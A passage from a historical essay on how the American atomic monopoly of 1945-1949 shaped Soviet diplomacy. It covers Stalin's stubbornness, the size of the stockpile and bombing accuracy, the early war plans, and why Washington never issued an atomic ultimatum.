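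A more frightening bomb might not change the answer. If the damage doubles to 1,000, the expected loss rises to 20. But if the Americans use their greater power to double their later demands, R rises to 50. So a frightened government can have more reason to be stubborn than a relaxed one, if it thinks the opponent is unlikely to attack over the current dispute.

In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says Stalin reasoned roughly that if he made one concession, the Americans would ask for more, so the Soviet side had to become even more difficult than before. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko also conclude that Hiroshima hardened Stalin's policy in the short term, according to a 2009 Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. Stalin said that blackmail was unacceptable and that "we therefore gave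 no grounds for thinking that anything could intimidate us."

For the same reason, Stalin's public statements are poor evidence of what he felt. He would have wanted to tell Werth that the bomb frightened only people with weak nerves whether he was terrified of it or indifferent to it. American officials could not tell from the interview how afraid he was, and that uncertainty was useful to him.

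Stalin did make some concessions. In November 1946, less than a month after Molotov's UN speech, he told Molotov to "make all possible concessions to Byrnes" so that they could finish the peace treaties with Germany's former allies. Molotov then gave ground on the administration of Trieste, a port that both Italy and Yugoslavia claimed. Pechatnov thinks that Stalin had secured his main goals and was tired of haggling over minor points. Byrnes and his advisers, however, credited the concessions entirely to their own firmness. Stalin had worried that they would draw this conclusion, and the fact that they did suggests that R was more than a product of his suspicious mind. He could still accept R when he wanted an agreement badly enough.

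Being difficult also hurt the Soviet Union. In Holloway's view, it probably ended cooperation with the West sooner than Stalin had expected. It also strengthened the Western belief that the Soviet Union was expansionist, and so helped bring about NATO in 1949.

### What the spies reported

Some of Stalin's confidence came from espionage. By June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov's team used that design for the first Soviet bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Kurchatov originally scheduled the bomb for 1947, so Stalin had good private grounds for telling Werth that the monopoly could not last long. The best estimates suggest that without the intelligence, the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb until 1951 or 1952.

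Moscow also had a fair idea of how small the American arsenal was, though few people in the American government knew the total. According to the Carnegie Quarterly, Soviet leaders knew thanks to Fuchs that the United States had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. (A table in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives fifty for 1948.) Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, so the 1948 figure must have come from estimates or other sources. Still, the historian Vojtech Mastny also concludes that Soviet intelligence reported the number accurately enough.

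This information was only partly reassuring. It showed Stalin that the United States could not win a war with atomic bombs alone, which made a surprise attack unlikely. But nine to thirteen bombs was close to the number that, by Gromyko's account, had driven the General Staff to despair, and in 1950 Stalin worried that even "a few" could destroy Moscow. Soviet agents had also obtained American and British contingency plans that involved using atomic weapons, although historians do not know how much detail reached Stalin.

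Beria did not fully trust his own sources. During the war he had suspected that the reports from Britain were a trap to make the Soviet Union waste money. In 1949, just after the first Soviet test, he asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether this explosion had looked the same.

### The campaign for a ban

Stalin's other remedy in the Werth interview was a ban, and Soviet diplomats worked hard for it. In his UN speech, Molotov proposed a resolution for general disarmament that would begin with a ban on the military use of atomic energy. *Reactions to Disarmament*, a newspaper report from New York the next day, carried the subheading "Will There Be Full Safeguards?" Molotov was asking the United States to give up a weapon that the Soviet Union did not have, so Moscow stood to lose little if the resolution passed.

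The campaign could be useful even without a ban. Molotov warned the delegates that carrying out plans to drop atomic bombs on cities would seriously affect world opinion. If American leaders believed this, they would expect more political damage from using the bomb and be less likely to use it. In the model, the campaign was an attempt to lower p, the chance that the Americans would carry out an atomic threat.

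Michael Gordin, a historian of science, describes a public-relations effort that Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, directed from 1946. It was meant to embarrass the United States out of using its advantage and to assure Moscow's client states that they were safe without a Soviet bomb. Molotov later gave a similar reason for his UN speech, saying he had wanted to make "our people feel more or less confident".

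These messages did not fit together very well, because it was hard to see why the world urgently needed to outlaw bombs that frightened only the weak-nerved. But the messages were useful with different audiences. Soviet citizens and allies needed to hear that they could stand up to the Americans, while Western voters had to be persuaded that using the bomb would be a crime.

### How far Stalin discounted the bomb

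Stalin plausibly meant most of what he told Werth. He demobilized his army through 1946 and 1947, which he probably would not have done if he had expected an attack. He told several people that he expected the next world war in perhaps twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. In 1949 he said the United States was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel it. Holloway himself writes, in a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in 1995, that Stalin did not think the bomb had made his divisions less valuable. On this view, the monopoly had little effect on Soviet decisions except the one to build a bomb.

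Almost all of this is compatible with fear. Stalin could believe that the bomb would not decide a war and that no war was coming soon, and still be very anxious to avoid one in which he might lose Moscow. After the 1949 test he said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union. He probably believed the military judgment he gave Werth, but he was probably pretending to be indifferent.

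Holloway concludes that the monopoly made Moscow both more careful about using force and less willing to compromise. These effects are compatible because a diplomatic refusal carried almost no risk of atomic attack, while an act of force carried much more. If Molotov refused a demand at a conference, the meeting would break up and nobody would be bombed. If Soviet troops attacked Western ones, a war might follow, and Stalin had good reason to think the Americans would use atomic bombs in it. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin but left the airlift largely alone.

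Some historians argue that the monopoly encouraged Stalin to take risks. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* replies that they confuse obstinacy with a willingness to escalate, which seems right for most of the period. But the chapter also concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American atomic response when making decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons for caution, including a ruined country and an opponent with a far larger economy.

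Much of the evidence for private alarm comes from memoirs, which makes it less reliable. Gromyko and Molotov recalled these events, in some cases decades later, knowing that the Soviet Union had since matched the United States. They had some reason to make Stalin look farsighted and the Americans menacing. According to the New York Review of Books, one historian who had been at Potsdam as a junior official claimed to have overheard Stalin order the project accelerated, but his book had too many serious errors for the story to be strong evidence.

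The documents from the time are less vivid. They include the August decree, the military plans for air defense and Stalin's cable of 9 December 1945 about not giving in to intimidation. The decree and the plans show that Stalin's government took the weapon seriously. The cable shows that he thought concessions would bring more pressure, though the passages Pechatnov published from it do not mention the bomb. The case that Soviet leaders were deliberately stubborn is therefore strong, but how much the bomb contributed to this is less certain. The case that the bomb restrained the Soviet use of force depends more heavily on inference from what Moscow chose not to do.

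## What the American arsenal could do to the Soviet Union

Soviet spies correctly reported that the United States had few atomic bombs. But D, the damage a target would suffer if the threatener carried out its threat, also depended on whether American crews could assemble the bombs, fly them deep into the Soviet Union and drop them close to something important. Until at least late 1948, they would have had serious trouble doing this. Even so, the attack that American officers were planning by 1949 might have killed more than two million people if it had gone as intended.

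### The stockpile

The usual stockpile figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet from the 1990s. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in the reference work *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives higher figures.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Built that year | Total yield in megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
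| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two series probably don't conflict. Each of Gartner's figures is the average of the department's figures for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary (110 is halfway between 50 and 170). *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), an essay on the early war plans, puts the stock at barely fifty in June 1948. This suggests that the department's counts are from around the middle of each year, and that somebody later interpolated to estimate year-end totals. If so, the United States had between 170 and 200 bombs when the monopoly ended. The fact sheet may also explain why the Carnegie Quarterly gives fifty-six bombs for 1948, which is the sum of the original thirteen and the forty-three new ones, before subtracting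 six retirements.

Very few Americans knew any of this. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, some senior officers and a few others could answer. The officers who wrote the 1947 war plans had to guess, and they counted on at least a hundred bombs, about twice as many as existed in June 1948.

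### Bombers, bases and assembly crews

Until 1948 only the B-29 could deliver an atomic bomb, and it carried one at a time (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). *The Soviet Union versus the United States* reports that from 1946 to mid-1948 the Air Force had only about 30 to 35 suitably modified B-29s, all in one bomb group at Roswell, New Mexico. (Battle counts 22 in 1947.) The United States had more atomic bombers than atomic bombs in 1947, but by mid-1948 it had so many bombs that some aircraft would have had to make a second trip to use them all.

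The B-29 could not reach Soviet targets from the United States, so planners relied on airfields in Britain, Egypt and Okinawa. Some of these were poor, according to Battle. An assessment at the time called the few 6,000-foot runways in Britain "inadequate for the B-29 and marginal for the B-50", the B-29's improved successor. The region around Cairo and Suez had only one suitable runway longer than 7,000 feet. Air Force leaders privately accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions.

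A president could not have punished a Soviet refusal with an atomic attack the next day. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the bombs in the United States, and crews would have had to take them apart for shipping and reassemble them overseas. In 1948 a team of thirty-nine people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could ready only two a day. At that rate the fifty bombs of mid-1948 would have taken twenty-five days, not counting transport. According to *Year of Crisis*, a chapter of an Air Force history, the Roswell unit would also have needed five days to pull its bomb commanders out of staff jobs, form crews and make some practice flights.

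The force grew quickly in the second half of 1948. By the end of September, seventy crews had trained for atomic operations, and the Air Force expected to have as many as two hundred modified aircraft by December. It was also starting to receive the B-36, which had a range of 7,200 miles and could reach the Soviet Union over the Arctic from American bases. But about a third of the B-29s were out of service at any given time, and Battle reports that only 44 percent of the aircraft in Strategic Air Command, the long-range bombing force, were ready for combat in 1949.

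### LeMay's attack on Dayton

General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948 and doubted that its crews could hit their targets. They had earned tolerable practice scores under easy conditions. Most crews stayed at or below 15,000 feet to spare their engines, and most radar targets were reflectors that showed up clearly on the screen. Even so, the Roswell unit reported errors of up to 4,000 feet on some radar missions in 1948.

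About three months after he took over Strategic Air Command, LeMay ordered the whole command to simulate a high-altitude night attack on Dayton, Ohio. *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command* (Meilinger 2014) reports that in one group of fifteen B-36s, six turned back or never started, and three more failed to "drop" because their radar malfunctioned. Over 303 simulated bombing runs, the circular error probable (the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs fall) was 10,100 feet, or nearly two miles.

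Other accounts give the average miss, which was two miles according to Meilinger and 10,900 feet according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The circular error probable is the median miss. If the misses are normally distributed around the target, the average should be about 6 percent larger than the median, or roughly 10,750 feet, which is close to both figures.

Under the same assumption, the chance that a bomb lands within a distance r of its aim point is

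1 − 0.5^((r / CEP)²)

where CEP is the circular error probable. When r equals the CEP, the formula gives one half, as it should. For r equal to one mile (5,280 feet), the ratio is 0.52 and its square is 0.27, so the chance is about 17 percent. If American crews had dropped all fifty bombs of mid-1948 with this accuracy, about nine would have landed within a mile of their targets. With a CEP of 3,000 feet, which American planners assumed in 1949, the chance rises to 88 percent and the nine bombs become forty-four.

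The figure of nine hits holds only if every bomber arrives. In early 1950 a Pentagon evaluation group estimated that the command would lose a third of its bombers in a night raid and half in a daylight one. If all the night losses came before the bombers reached their targets, nine hits would fall to about six. In 1948 Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, had told his colleagues that he had "honest and sincere misgivings" about sending unescorted bombers deep into Soviet territory. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but the evaluation group's estimate suggests that his misgivings were reasonable.

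The formula also assumes that crews aim at the right place. Crews knew where Dayton was, but for Soviet cities they had target folders with old and often inaccurate photographs. Much of the newer information came from interviews with former soldiers who had fought against the Soviet Union.

However, a bomb can do damage more than a mile away, and more than half of the fifty bombs would have landed within two miles of their aim points. A crew that missed a refinery by that distance might spare the refinery and destroy a residential district, so poor accuracy reduced the damage to industry more than the number of deaths. Accuracy also improved with training. LeMay opened a school for selected crews in June 1949, and after eight classes bombing scores had risen by more than 50 percent. The 17 percent estimate therefore applies to a badly trained force around the start of 1949, and it probably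 understates what the same force could do by the end of that year.

### What the Soviet army could do in return

The Soviet Union could take Western Europe, although it could not bomb American cities with atomic weapons. American planners thought it could expand its roughly 175 divisions to 320 within thirty days of mobilizing. In March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers, including the United States, could field ten divisions and some brigades against an attack.

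The National Security Council's *U.S. Objectives With Respect to the USSR* (NSC 20/4, 1948) estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. At the same time, they could occupy important points in the Far East and bombard Britain heavily with aircraft and missiles. Other American analyses estimated that the Soviets could conquer Western Europe in as little as two months.

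NSC 20/4 qualifies these numbers in a footnote, which explains that they describe capabilities rather than intentions and don't account for any Western response. The council thought that such a rapid advance would strain Soviet supply lines and the Soviet economy, and that American strategic attacks might prevent Moscow from holding what it had seized. It also judged that the Soviet government was probably not planning a deliberate war.

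The threat to Europe still weakened American coercion in two ways. First, the Soviet offensive could reach Britain and the area around Cairo, where the American bombers needed to land, so a successful advance could have reduced D by closing airfields. Second, if the United States carried out an atomic threat, Soviet conventional forces might overrun its allies within months. In the simple model, that risk lowers p, the threat's credibility.

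### How the war plans used the bomb

American planners assumed they would first lose ground in Europe. Western troops would withdraw, mostly to Britain and the Cairo-Suez area, while bombers attacked Soviet industry. The United States would then spend years mobilizing an army to retake the Continent or threaten Russia directly. The plan repeated the strategy of the Second World War, with atomic bombs replacing much of the conventional bombing, and the planners did not expect the bombs alone to win the war.

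The number of bombs they wanted rose with each plan, as Battle's figures show. The last column uses the Department of Energy's counts.

| Plan | Date | Intended atomic attack | Bombs in stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broiler | Fall 1947 | 34 bombs on 24 cities, repeated if necessary | 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 |
| Halfmoon | Spring 1948 | 70 bombs to destroy 72 percent of oil production, with more to follow | 50 in 1948 |
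| Trojan | January 1949 | 147 bombs on 70 cities | 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 |
| Offtackle | Drafted 1949, approved February 1950 | 220 bombs on 104 cities | 170 in 1949, 299 in 1950 |

Oil was an attractive target because, according to an earlier set of plans called Pincher, 67 percent of Soviet production was in seventeen cities. But the Air Force could not have executed Pincher either. One of its generals conceded that the planners' charts showed more bases than the Air Force could soon supply with aircraft. By 1950 the shortage of bombs had eased and other shortages had become more important. The evaluation group that studied Offtackle found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights the plan required, and only if the bombers had first call on transport aircraft.

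Under Trojan, bombers would attack thirty cities in the first two weeks while other aircraft photographed the remaining forty, for which the Air Force lacked adequate target information. The bombers would attack those forty by the thirtieth day. By then most of the stockpile would be gone, and the next steps would depend on how fast the United States could build more bombs.

### The Harmon committee's estimate

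In October 1948, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked what an attack of this kind would achieve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the question to six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. Their May 1949 report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), assumed that every bomb in Trojan would reach its target area, because their instructions left the chances of delivery to a separate study. It also assumed a circular error probable of 3,000 feet, less than a third of the error LeMay's crews had recorded over Dayton.

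On these favorable assumptions, the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure or otherwise harm another 4 million, in cities with a total population of 28 million. Battle's figure of 147 bombs implies about 18,000 deaths per bomb, close to the lowest estimates for Nagasaki and far below those for Hiroshima. The committee also expected at least moderate destruction over roughly 460 square miles, or about three square miles per bomb. That is the area of a circle with a radius of one mile, so the one-mile test in the accuracy calculation is reasonable.

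Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run critically short. The loss of steel plants would hurt mainly over the longer term, and a shortage of synthetic rubber would not become critical in the first year. But Soviet troops would begin the war with stockpiles of fuel, tanks and ammunition. The Harmon report concluded that the bombing would not seriously impair their initial advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Soviet capabilities would decline only afterwards, as fuel and equipment ran down.

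The committee also did not expect the bombing to bring about surrender or critically weaken the Soviet leadership's control. It thought the attack would confirm the government's propaganda about foreigners in the minds of most Soviet citizens and increase their will to fight. A minority might turn against the regime, but too few to affect the war much. The committee expected a psychological crisis that the West could exploit if its armed forces and propagandists acted quickly. That would have been difficult with Western ground troops retreating.

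Harmon and colleagues still called the bomb "the only means of rapidly inflicting shock and serious damage" on the Soviet capacity for war, and wanted the United States to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible early on. The Joint Chiefs accepted the report in general but with reservations. They stressed the heavier damage to oil and described the findings on morale as informed opinion on a subject that did not allow firm answers. That description seems fair, because the committee had consulted experts and read widely about Russian history but had no previous atomic attack on seventy cities to study.

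If fewer bombs arrived, the committee expected deaths to fall in proportion, to about 750,000 if only a quarter did. Either toll would have been enormous, but Stalin's government had just survived a war that killed about ten times as many of its people as the committee's worst case. Stalin could reasonably believe that his state would survive an atomic attack too. This gave him a reason to think the Americans could not simply dictate terms, even though an attack was still unacceptable to him.

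### Moscow under a few bombs

Soviet leaders lived in Moscow, and the threat to that city may have frightened them more than national totals of damage would suggest. Soviet generals had despaired at the thought of ten or fifteen bombs, and Stalin later worried that even a few could destroy the capital. The Broiler planners set aside seven bombs for Moscow. If all seven had reached the city and been dropped with the accuracy of the Dayton exercise, the chance of at least one landing within a mile of its aim point would have been about 73 percent. If each bomber had a one-in-three chance of not arriving, that falls to about 57 percent. So a force that would fail badly at destroying Soviet industry could still have a better than even chance of wrecking a large part of central Moscow. If Soviet leaders cared greatly about their own lives and their capital, D was already large in 1947, although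 the bombs might have taken weeks to arrive.

Time also favored the United States in one respect, because it could keep building bombs during the war. According to NSC 20/4, Soviet forces were capable of submarine warfare and a limited number of one-way bomber flights, but not of a sustained and decisive attack on American territory. At the 1949 rate of production, the United States would have added about ten bombs a month, or 20 to 60 in the two to six months that the Soviet army might need to overrun Europe. A Soviet government that survived the first month could expect further attacks for as long as the war went on and the Americans had bases within range.

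The Americans had no reliable way to destroy the Soviet bomb program. Harmon and colleagues noted that intelligence on Soviet atomic plants was too poor to justify aiming any of the bombs reserved for them, and they saw no sign that attacking the seventy cities would destroy much of the program by accident. The Americans therefore could not have relied on Trojan to prolong their monopoly.

Washington's friends in Europe also wanted above all to avoid a long war. *Year of Crisis* describes their fear in late 1948 that a Soviet occupation followed by an American liberation would leave the Continent worse off than the last war had. They wanted American atomic bombs to deter a Soviet attack, but an American ultimatum over Poland or Romania might have started the war they feared.

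## Why Washington never issued an atomic ultimatum

Washington never issued an atomic ultimatum, which would have named a demand, set a deadline and promised to bomb Soviet cities if Moscow refused. The arsenal's weakness was only part of the reason, since even a slow and inaccurate attack could have killed a great many people. American leaders also had little wish to carry out such a threat, and Soviet leaders had grounds to suspect this, so p was low in the simple model.

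Because p is a Soviet belief, an American restraint lowered it only if Moscow knew about it. Stalin could follow demobilization in the newspapers, but he had much less access to what Truman told his advisers. Private restraints still mattered because they made Washington less likely to issue a threat.

### An assessment from February 1946

*The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations*, an essay by Arnold Wolfers of the Yale Institute of International Studies, concluded that the bomb had not helped American diplomacy. Wolfers had only the first seven months of the monopoly to judge, because the essay is a chapter in the draft of Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues' *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), dated 15 February 1946. The typescript is held in an online archive of nuclear documents from the Marshall Islands. It is an academic work, not a government paper, although one copy bears a note marking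 it as General Dwight Eisenhower's property.

Wolfers thought the bomb had won no concessions and might even have hindered them. The disputes with Moscow concerned what most Americans saw as "far-away regions", the words Neville Chamberlain had used about Czechoslovakia. He wrote that the United States would not drop atomic bombs on Russia over democracy in Eastern Europe, "and the Soviet leaders know it."

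In November 1945 Byrnes and Bevin both publicly denied using the bomb to get their way. Wolfers thought they were giving up very little. If they did want to use the bomb as a big stick, he wrote, "it would not be much of a stick", and the Soviets would only become more resentful and resist harder. He had no access to Soviet papers, so his claim about what Soviet leaders knew was a guess. It fits fairly well with Stalin's telegrams from the London conference, in which he worried about isolation and did not mention the bomb.

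### Soldiers, voters and allies

After the Second World War the United States sent its forces home, which a government preparing to risk another war does not usually do. The air arm, which would have had to carry out an atomic threat, shrank from 230 groups to 55 by 1947, and only two of those were operationally effective, according to Battle. In 1948 the armed services asked for a combined budget of $29 billion and calculated that they needed $23.6 billion just to keep what they had. Truman held to a ceiling of $15 billion, partly because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. That fear also made him unlikely to threaten Moscow with atomic bombs.

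Public opinion also restrained Washington, and Moscow could see that it did. Wolfers judged that no American government could win support for a preventive war, meaning a war started now because the opponent will be stronger later. He conceded that this might change if Americans began to fear that the Soviet Union would expand by force once it had its own bomb.

The public might have behaved very differently once a war had started. George Allen warned in his *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (September 1948) that public opinion might force the use of atomic weapons even if the president opposed it. He thought Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided. Both judgments can be right, because the probability of an atomic attack depended on the demand. Moscow could reasonably think an attack very unlikely if it refused to hold elections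 in Poland, and quite likely if it invaded France.

America's allies were within reach of the Red Army, and a larger atomic stockpile did not remove the danger to them. In April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* still expressed doubt that an atomic attack would keep Soviet forces out of Western Europe or make Moscow ask for terms, even if it destroyed every planned target. Stalin could see as easily as the Americans that if they attacked him over Romania, they might lose France.

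### Truman and the custody of the bombs

Truman disliked the bomb more than his public defense of Hiroshima suggested. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, portrays him as having no intention of using it again if he could help it. Truman had put all the bombs in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and he told its commissioners twice in the spring of 1948 that he never wanted to order another atomic attack.

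On 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal formally asked Truman to transfer custody of the atomic bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission to the armed services. He argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, and that the people who would use the weapon needed practice in handling it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the issue was civilian control.

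Truman told the group, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." He said it killed women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, complained that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy went to weapons, and said this made no sense if nobody was going to use them. Truman ended the meeting by saying it was "no time to be juggling an atom bomb around". Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's request.

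This account comes from Lilienthal's diary and may be one-sided, since Lilienthal had won the argument. Truman may also have sounded more reluctant with the commissioners than with officers. That September, military leaders briefed him on storage buildings in Britain that would cut ten days from the time needed to use the bombs. He told them he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but that nobody should doubt he would make it if necessary. It is hard to imagine him thinking that a dispute over Romania made an atomic attack necessary.

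### NSC 30

Before September 1948 the United States had no written policy on whether it would use atomic bombs in a war. Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked for one in May. He explained that the services were planning on the assumption that they could use the bomb, but some people in government were questioning this on moral grounds. The National Security Council responded with NSC 30, which it adopted on 16 September.

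The council concluded that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and effectively in a war, and must plan accordingly. The president alone would decide whether to use them, and the council recommended not deciding in advance whether, when or in what circumstances he would.

The drafters gave several reasons for this silence. Nobody could predict the circumstances of a future war, and an open debate would confront the public with a moral question before an emergency had made the stakes clear. News of any official discussion would also reach Moscow, and the drafters wrote that the Soviets should "never be given the slightest reason to believe" that the United States would even consider not using the bomb. Such news would also alarm Western Europeans, whose sense of security depended largely on the American bomb.

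Walton Butterworth of the State Department objected in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs (Butterworth)* that the paper was less neutral than it looked. The armed services would now plan every major war around atomic weapons, so when war came they would have little choice but to recommend using them, and the president would have to agree. He concluded that "in effect, the paper actually decides the issue," which was probably true for a large war.

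NSC 30, however, did not contain a policy of threats. Its conclusions apply "in the event of hostilities", and its drafters did not list demands that the bomb might support or suggest how a diplomat should mention it. They wanted to deter an attack on the West by convincing Moscow that it would bring an atomic response. Truman's public remarks had a similar purpose. The council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952) quotes him in April 1949 saying that he "would not hesitate" to use the bomb again if the welfare of the United States required it and the world's democracies were at stake, but he did not ask Moscow to withdraw from anywhere.

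### The advocates of an ultimatum

Some prominent people wanted to threaten Moscow while only the West had the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for it in print and in speeches over several years. He wanted a world government with a monopoly of major weapons and saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. In an October 1945 article, quoted in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, he proposed giving Moscow time to consider joining a confederation. If it still refused, he thought war would be justified, and "A casus belli would not be difficult to find." In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong Western alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you".

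Russell's defenders point out that he expected Moscow to give way. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for immediate war from calling for a threat of war, and threats expected to work from those that are not. He argues that Russell publicly favored a threat he thought would probably succeed, at least until 1947. Russell explicitly rejected unconditional war in a letter of September 1945, writing that an American war for world empire was the one thing that could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

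Russell's confidence faded in 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and further Soviet refusals to accept international control of atomic energy. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that communism "must be wiped out" and that "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He later denied having supported a preventive war, but when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated one, he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He added that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. Perkins's distinction is fair to Russell's intentions, but if Moscow had refused, the consequences for Soviet cities would have been the same.

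Winston Churchill, by then leader of the opposition with no power to act, wanted something more limited. Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, paraphrased their conversations in an April 1948 letter, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Under Secretary*. Churchill wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or, in Douglas's words, "we will raze their cities." Churchill thought that war would become certain once Moscow had the bomb, and that the Soviets would yield if the West made the threat now.

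Churchill was vaguer in public. In January 1948 he told the House of Commons that the best chance of preventing war was to "bring the matter to a head" and reach a settlement before it was too late, according to the newspaper report *Serious Drift*. He used nearly the same words at his party's conference in October. The Spectator (1948) wrote that he certainly did not mean a preventive war. It was right in that he expected Moscow to back down, but his private proposal was much closer to war than the magazine supposed. By March 1949 he was saying that nobody should take "violent or precipitate action" for the moment, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Time Limited Before Showdown With Russia Must Come*.

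The American officers studied in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) were mostly interested in striking first and said little about bargaining. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who sat on the board evaluating the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, was willing to knock "hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs". General Orvil Anderson had argued in a report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would be defense.

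The Bikini board brought a version of this argument to the president. In its final report, in December 1947, the board wrote that "Offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense" in an atomic war, and that the United States had to be ready to take them before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these paragraphs for Truman's attention and noted that such a change was a political decision and his to make. In his covering letter, Forrestal referred to a law that would oblige the president to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile thinks this wording let Forrestal avoid endorsing preventive war outright.

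The board was mainly concerned with a future enemy that had its own atomic bombs. Its proposal for a surprise attack would not have helped Byrnes in Romania, because such an attack comes without a demand that Moscow could meet. Only Russell and Churchill were proposing to use atomic threats to force concessions from Moscow, and neither held office.

### Why officials refused

Wolfers considered what would happen if Washington threatened atomic attack to make the Soviet Union join a world government, and Moscow gave in. Moscow might sign an agreement, but he did not expect it to let foreign troops or officials take control of Soviet territory and resources. Soviet scientists could then go back to work on a bomb, and Washington would have to keep threatening Moscow indefinitely.

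If Moscow refused an ultimatum and the United States attacked and won, the Americans would have to govern the Soviet Union, and Wolfers doubted that they would know what to do with it. He expected a bitter population to seek revenge as soon as the occupying troops left, as the Germans had after the First World War. The American public was already tired of occupation duty in Germany and Japan. Only "a fascist regime", he wrote, would want to train tens of thousands of men to hold down a country of that size. Bernard Brodie, the book's editor, argued that bombing was the worst way to coerce smaller states because it combined the most indiscriminate destruction with the least direct control.

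This is a strong argument against Russell's plan, which required permanent control over what Soviet factories and laboratories did, but a weaker one against Churchill's. Western governments could have seen whether Soviet troops had left eastern Germany, and if the troops had left, nobody would have had to occupy Russia. Douglas did not explain what was wrong with Churchill's idea. He told his superior in Washington, "You know better than I the practical infirmities", said some of them were political, and recommended a show of Western strength that might deter Moscow.

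Moral objections also mattered. Gentile attributes the refusal partly to a widely held ideal that Americans do not strike first, and partly to the lack of a clear standard for when a preventive war would be justified. Soviet talk of defeating capitalism hardly justified one, and it was unclear whether a first Soviet bomb would. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

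### How long the monopoly would last

The case for acting soon depended on how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Guesses ranged from two years to never. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected many of them, including these:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably nearer 1965 |
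| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Groves knew more secrets than almost anyone, but his forecast of when the Soviets would build a bomb was one of the least accurate. He had quietly secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project, but Groves apparently didn't account for espionage, and he underestimated what Stalin could force a poor country to do. Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war tended to give shorter estimates. Many people predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need five years, and in 1948 they were still predicting five more. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948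 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this was a bad guess.

These errors made it seem that little would be lost by waiting. In September 1948, the CIA's probable date implied that the monopoly would last almost five more years, but it lasted only about eleven more months. Even someone who favored an ultimatum had a reason to delay it. The American stockpile more than tripled between mid-1948 and mid-1949, so if the monopoly was going to last until 1953, a threat in 1951 or 1952 would have had a much larger arsenal behind it.

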